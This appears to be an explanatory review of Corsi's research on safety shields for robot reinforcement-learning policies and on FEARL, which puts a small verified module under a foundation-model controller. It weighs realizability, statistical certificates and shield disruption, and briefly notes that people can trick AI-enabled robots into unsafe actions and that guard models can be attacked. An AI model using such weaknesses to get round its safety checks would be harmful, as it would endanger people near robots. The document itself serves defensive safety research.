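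The guided shield was faster in every case, but searching the list also takes time. With one navigation policy, the shield was on for only 1.3 per cent of steps, but an episode took 1.6 times as long as without a shield. The slowdown also depends on the shield, which in these tests had 1,000 logical formulas to check. These multiples are relative to a very small network that runs quickly, so a large one doesn't necessarily make the robot too slow.

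In mapless navigation, the team skipped the second step to save time, so the guarantee is only statistical and the shield may be off on some unsafe inputs. Marabou also couldn't have detected an obstacle between two laser beams, because it doesn't show up in the input. Corsi and colleagues therefore promise only that the robot will follow the listed rules, not that it will never crash. Even in Particle World, the guarantee is limited, because the team typically counted a violation only when the wrong action won by a set margin, as in the TurtleBot study.

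This work appears to contradict Corsi's thesis, in which he argues against hard-coded shields. He wrote that they guarantee obedience but go against the idea of reinforcement learning, which is to let a robot find its own solutions. If a shield blocks every risky action during training, the robot never learns what those actions lead to, and it may miss good strategies that pass close to danger. Corsi cites research in which restricting exploration made policies much worse, and a driving study in which it made them so cautious that they could end up not moving at all. The ICONIP paper, which came out in the same period as the shielding paper, repeats the objection.

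The thesis mentions shields during training and afterwards, but this argument applies only to those used during training. Verification-guided shielding adds the shield after the policy has finished learning. By then the policy has already tried risky actions in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, so the shield can't limit what it learns. The shield limits only what the robot does afterwards, and only in regions that may be unsafe.

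Adding the shield late creates a different problem, though, because the policy has never learned to work with it. If the policy drives the robot towards a wall and the shield turns it left, the policy may turn it right again at the next step, leaving the robot stuck in a loop. Corsi and colleagues also plan to use their method during training, to make policies safer before deployment. If the shield replaces actions at that stage, the thesis's objection will apply again.

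## What is he working on at UC Irvine now?

At Irvine, Corsi works on shields that can always provide a safe action. He also works on safety guarantees for robots that run on foundation models, which are far too large to verify.

### Shields that never run out of safe actions

In a tight corner, rules that are sensible on their own can together forbid every action. For example, one rule may forbid going forward or turning left when an obstacle is close on the left, while another forbids going forward or turning right when one is close on the right. A simple filter that checks each proposed action against the rules detects this conflict only once the robot is in the corner. Stopping doesn't always solve the problem, since a boat still drifts with its motors off.

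A set of rules is *realizable* if this can never happen:

∀o ∀h ∃a : φ(a, o, h)

Here, o is what the robot observes, h is the shield's memory of earlier steps, a is an action, and φ means that the action obeys every rule. The formula means that whatever the robot sees and has done before, at least one safe action remains.

Rules that link one step to the next can clash in ways that are hard to spot. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), including Corsi, find short sequences of events for which no shield could satisfy the rules, to show engineers why their rules fail. In one example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, y must be below x. If the environment picks 1 and then 2, the system needs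 a whole number between 1 and 2, which doesn't exist.

Older methods could guarantee realizability only for rules built from true-or-false statements, but a robot's speed and its distance from a wall are numbers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) extended shields to rules about numbers and other complex data. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to robots with continuous states and actions.

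Their check runs before the robot starts. It works like a game in which an opponent chooses the sensor readings and the shield's memory, and the shield must have a safe action for every choice. If it doesn't, the engineers have to change the rules. The rules contain a model of how the robot moves. Under one rule, for example, the robot may not turn right if any laser distance is below a threshold. The team calculates this threshold from the robot's dynamics and its largest possible turn.

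If rules can refer back to earlier values without limit, no algorithm is certain to finish the check. Kim and colleagues avoid this by turning rules about where a robot will be into rules about what it may do now. This works because the robot's next position follows from its current position and its action. They prove that the check always finishes for rules they can rewrite this way.

They needed memory for a rule that prevents loops by forbidding the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. To compare continuous actions, the shield sorts them into cells. With few cells and a long memory, the robot soon uses up its options. At the worst setting, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. At another setting, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that it still could.

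Four ordinary navigation policies collided in 1 to 4 per cent of runs without a shield, and never with one. Their success rates rose slightly, from 77–88 per cent to 80–92 per cent, when the shield also prevented loops and picked the safe turn closest to the one the policy chose. When the team removed one policy's laser readings, the robot crashed in 78 per cent of runs. A shield with only collision rules stopped the crashes, but the robot often went back and forth until time ran out, and only 40 per cent of runs succeeded. The full shield raised the success rate to 69 per cent, with collisions in about 1 per cent of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lasers missed. Realizability guarantees an action that obeys the rules, but the rules may not cover every obstacle.

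The paper also tested constrained reinforcement learning, the method Corsi favoured in his thesis. Kim and colleagues say it was marginally better than standard training, but their figures don't show that it was safer. The constrained policies collided in 5 to 9 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for the two fully trained standard policies.

Engineers still have to find rules that are both useful and realizable, and the search for a safe replacement action is still slow. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), by Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, also deals with speed. Its shield adapts as a robot discovers new obstacles, which is up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time.

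### FEARL: a small network makes the final choice

Corsi, Kim and Fox want a guarantee about the policy itself, not just a shield around it. Their 2026 paper introduces FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), which splits the policy in two. A large *Controller*, built from foundation models, reads the instruction and usually a camera image. It sends a short list of numbers, the *context*, to a small *Safety module* with two layers of 32 units. The Safety module also reads simple sensors, such as laser distances, and picks the action.

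Each number in the context must lie between −1 and 1. This limit is what makes verification possible. A Controller may misread an instruction or mistake a chair for a doorway, but the result is still a list of numbers within those limits. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know how the Controller works. It checks the following rule:

for every sensor reading s in the danger range and every context z, the module doesn't choose a forbidden action

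For a robot with a wall 0.15 metres ahead, this means no message from the Controller can make the module choose "forward". If the rule holds, it covers every Controller error except those about the task, and it still applies if someone replaces the Controller, provided that the new one uses the same limits and the Safety module stays the same. The Controller can still send the robot to the wrong target, as long as the robot hits nothing on the way.

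Usually the rule holds for only part of the input space. FEARL therefore adds verification-guided shielding outside the certified regions.

The team tested this in three simulations. In Playground, a disc moves towards a coloured target without leaving a square. The indoor task uses a wheeled robot, Stretch 2, and the outdoor task uses a four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2. For the indoor task, the team tried two Controllers, one they assembled themselves and one based on SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions. All figures are percentages.

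| Task | Input space certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Steps the shield changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.09 |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9 | 1.3 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 0.12 |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2 | 2.7 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor | 82.7 | 1.6 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 0.74 |

With the shield on, there were no violations in any task. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, all before deployment. These are good results for a method that relies on a pretrained model to perform a robot's task, and they show that the split doesn't stop the robot from learning.

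The SmolVLA result is less encouraging. Corsi, Kim and Fox describe the disruption from the shield as minimal, but here the success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points when the shield eliminated a violation rate of 2.7 per cent. The shield changed 1.13 per cent of steps, which could mean five or six changes in an episode of 500 steps. The success rate may have fallen because the policy and the shield get stuck in loops, which the rules from Kim and colleagues might prevent.

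This policy also had a larger certified region than the one with the custom Controller, but the shield changed about nine times as many of its steps. The team argued for verifying first partly because engineers would then know how much a robot depends on its shield. But engineers can't determine this from the certified share alone, because it also depends on where the robot goes, as the team acknowledges.

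### The physical robot

The team then ran a real Stretch 2, without an overhead image, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres with three targets marked on the floor. A language model interpreted the instruction, a tracking system supplied the robot's position, and the robot's laser scanner measured distances. The experiment therefore tests the Safety module on hardware but does not test a vision-language-action model.

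With the shield, the robot reached its target in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1 per cent) and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached its target in 11 episodes, but it collided in five (27.8 per cent). The shield apparently turned crashes into runs in which the robot failed to arrive.

The shield probably helped, because if it had made no difference, all five collisions would have happened in the unshielded runs only about 2 per cent of the time. But 18 shielded runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent.

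In one failure, the tracking system gave the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided the obstacles, as it should under FEARL, because the safety rules use only the laser. A fault in the laser is more serious, because when a beam returns no valid reading, the software enters the maximum distance of 3 metres and the robot treats the missing data as open space.

### How much do the certificates guarantee?

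The team calls the certified regions "provably safe" in the paper, but the certificates are statistical. They used an extended version of ε-ProVe, and in simulation they aimed for 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of inputs were unsafe. They drew 3,500 samples per region, which by the formula of Marzari and colleagues is enough for that confidence across up to about 4,200 regions at once. The search could create about a million regions, and the confidence would then fall to 97.5 per cent.

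The settings for the physical robot don't add up. The paper gives 100 samples, the same 0.5 per cent tolerance and a confidence of 97.6 per cent. The formula gives

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

and that is for a single region. Reaching 97.6 per cent would take about 745 samples. With only 100, the tolerance would have to be about 3.7 per cent. The stated figure does match 3,500 samples and a million regions, so it may be a leftover from other settings. Either way, the certificate for 77.1 per cent of the real robot's input space is much weaker than the paper states, unless the extended algorithm has a stronger bound than the original. The collision counts don't depend on this calculation.

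Sampling also weakens the guarantee about "every context". The custom indoor Controller uses three of its 12 context numbers to mark the target, giving one value to the chosen target and another to the other two. Contexts drawn at random from the whole range almost never have this pattern. If the extended algorithm samples contexts as the original samples sensor readings, the 0.5 per cent it may miss could, in principle, include every context the Controller sends. An exact verifier such as Marabou would rule out such misses. The Safety module is small enough that this is worth trying, though Corsi's team skipped exact verification for navigation in 2024.

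The certified percentages are also easy to misread, because the paper gives them as shares of the input domain, which includes inputs where no rule applies. Outdoors, the rules restrict the robot only within 2 metres of a boundary and only at certain headings, so no rule applies to 75 per cent of the combinations of position and heading. If the 82.7 per cent refers to the whole domain, the verifier may have certified as little as 31 per cent of the inputs where a rule does apply. In Playground, the same calculation gives at least 98 per cent.

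Corsi, Kim and Fox also prove three bounds on what happens while the robot runs. All three depend on the concentration of the robot's time, which is 1 if the robot spends its time evenly across the input space and higher if it keeps returning to the same inputs.

- The share of steps spent on unsafe inputs inside the certified region is at most the concentration times the tolerance times the certified share. This holds with the stated confidence.
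- The share of steps spent where the shield is on is at most the concentration times the uncertified share.
- The reward lost to the shield is at most the second bound times the number of steps times the largest possible reward.

Suppose 80 per cent of the input space is certified with a 0.5 per cent tolerance. If the robot spends its time evenly across the space, the first bound is 0.4 per cent of steps. If it spends half its time in 1 per cent of the space, the concentration is at least 50 and the bound rises to 20 per cent. Indoors the concentration may have no limit, because a laser beam that meets nothing within 3 metres always reads exactly 3, so the robot can spend many steps on inputs that take up no volume.

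The third bound is too loose to be useful indoors even in the best case. With SmolVLA, 8.8 per cent of the space is uncertified and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. If the largest reward is 1, the bound allows a loss of 44 points, but the best and worst possible episodes differ by only about 6. The authors say this bound explains why the shield disrupts the policy so little. The measured success rates are better evidence, and they show a substantial loss with SmolVLA.

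Realizability is again a problem for FEARL's indoor rules. When obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules forbid the robot to turn left, turn right or go forward, which are its only actions. The robot may never meet this situation in a small open arena, but it could in a cluttered room.

### Hazards that a distance sensor can't detect

Corsi, Kim and Fox acknowledge that their rules can use only what the simple sensors measure. A laser, for example, can measure the distance to a table but can't detect whether a glass is about to fall off it. They leave rules that depend on the meaning of a scene to future work.

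Other researchers consider such rules essential. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety means respecting physical limits, such as avoiding collisions. Decision safety means choosing actions that make sense in context. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, even if its arm touches nothing on the way. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and can trust it. FEARL addresses only action safety.

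In the guardrails paper, Joonkyung Kim (not Corsi's co-author Kyungmin Kim) and colleagues argue that verification before deployment can't cover tasks and surroundings that keep changing. They propose one gate that rejects bad plans and another that blocks dangerous movements, both outside the foundation model. FEARL could fit into the second gate. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also call for layered safeguards that account for context, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

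A safeguard is hard to build because it has to interpret a scene to judge it. Engineers often use another large model for this, but Joonkyung Kim and colleagues note that such models can hallucinate or be vulnerable to attacks themselves. A rule like "don't put fragile things near the edge" can't be written as a range of laser distances. FEARL leaves out such rules and uses simpler ones that a verifier can check. A home robot would need both kinds, but so far only the simpler kind comes with a certificate.

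### SAFRON and his stated views

In June 2025 Corsi announced on his home page that he was joining SAFRON, a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the call for proposals, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, DARPA asked how far anyone can guarantee that robots using foundation models will do only what people direct and intend. It was particularly interested in guarantees with clear assumptions, including probabilistic ones, and also welcomed proofs that some guarantee is impossible.

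The awards are small by DARPA's standards, at $100,000 to $300,000 for the equivalent of one person working full time for up to a year. The agency describes them as a way to explore early ideas for national security. The call closed in January 2025, and DARPA lists the topic as still within its period of performance. FEARL fits the call closely and appeared a year after Corsi joined, but that doesn't prove SAFRON funded it.

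In the same announcement, Corsi wrote that foundation models "cannot simply be treated as black boxes". FEARL's safety check still treats the Controller as a black box, assuming only that its output stays within fixed limits. Engineers can instead analyse the small module that chooses the action.

Corsi is also developing *world models*, which learn to predict what will happen next, so that a robot can anticipate events as well as react to them. In his May 2025 seminar at Irvine, he said that world models and foundation models create new safety challenges in complex, real-world environments. He is also interested in moving policies from simulation to real robots and making those policies respond quickly on drones, robot arms and aquatic robots.

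He appears to have made no public statement on AI policy or wider risks from AI. He discusses safety on his home page, in his curriculum vitae and in his seminar abstract, but only in terms of making robots and their controllers reliable.
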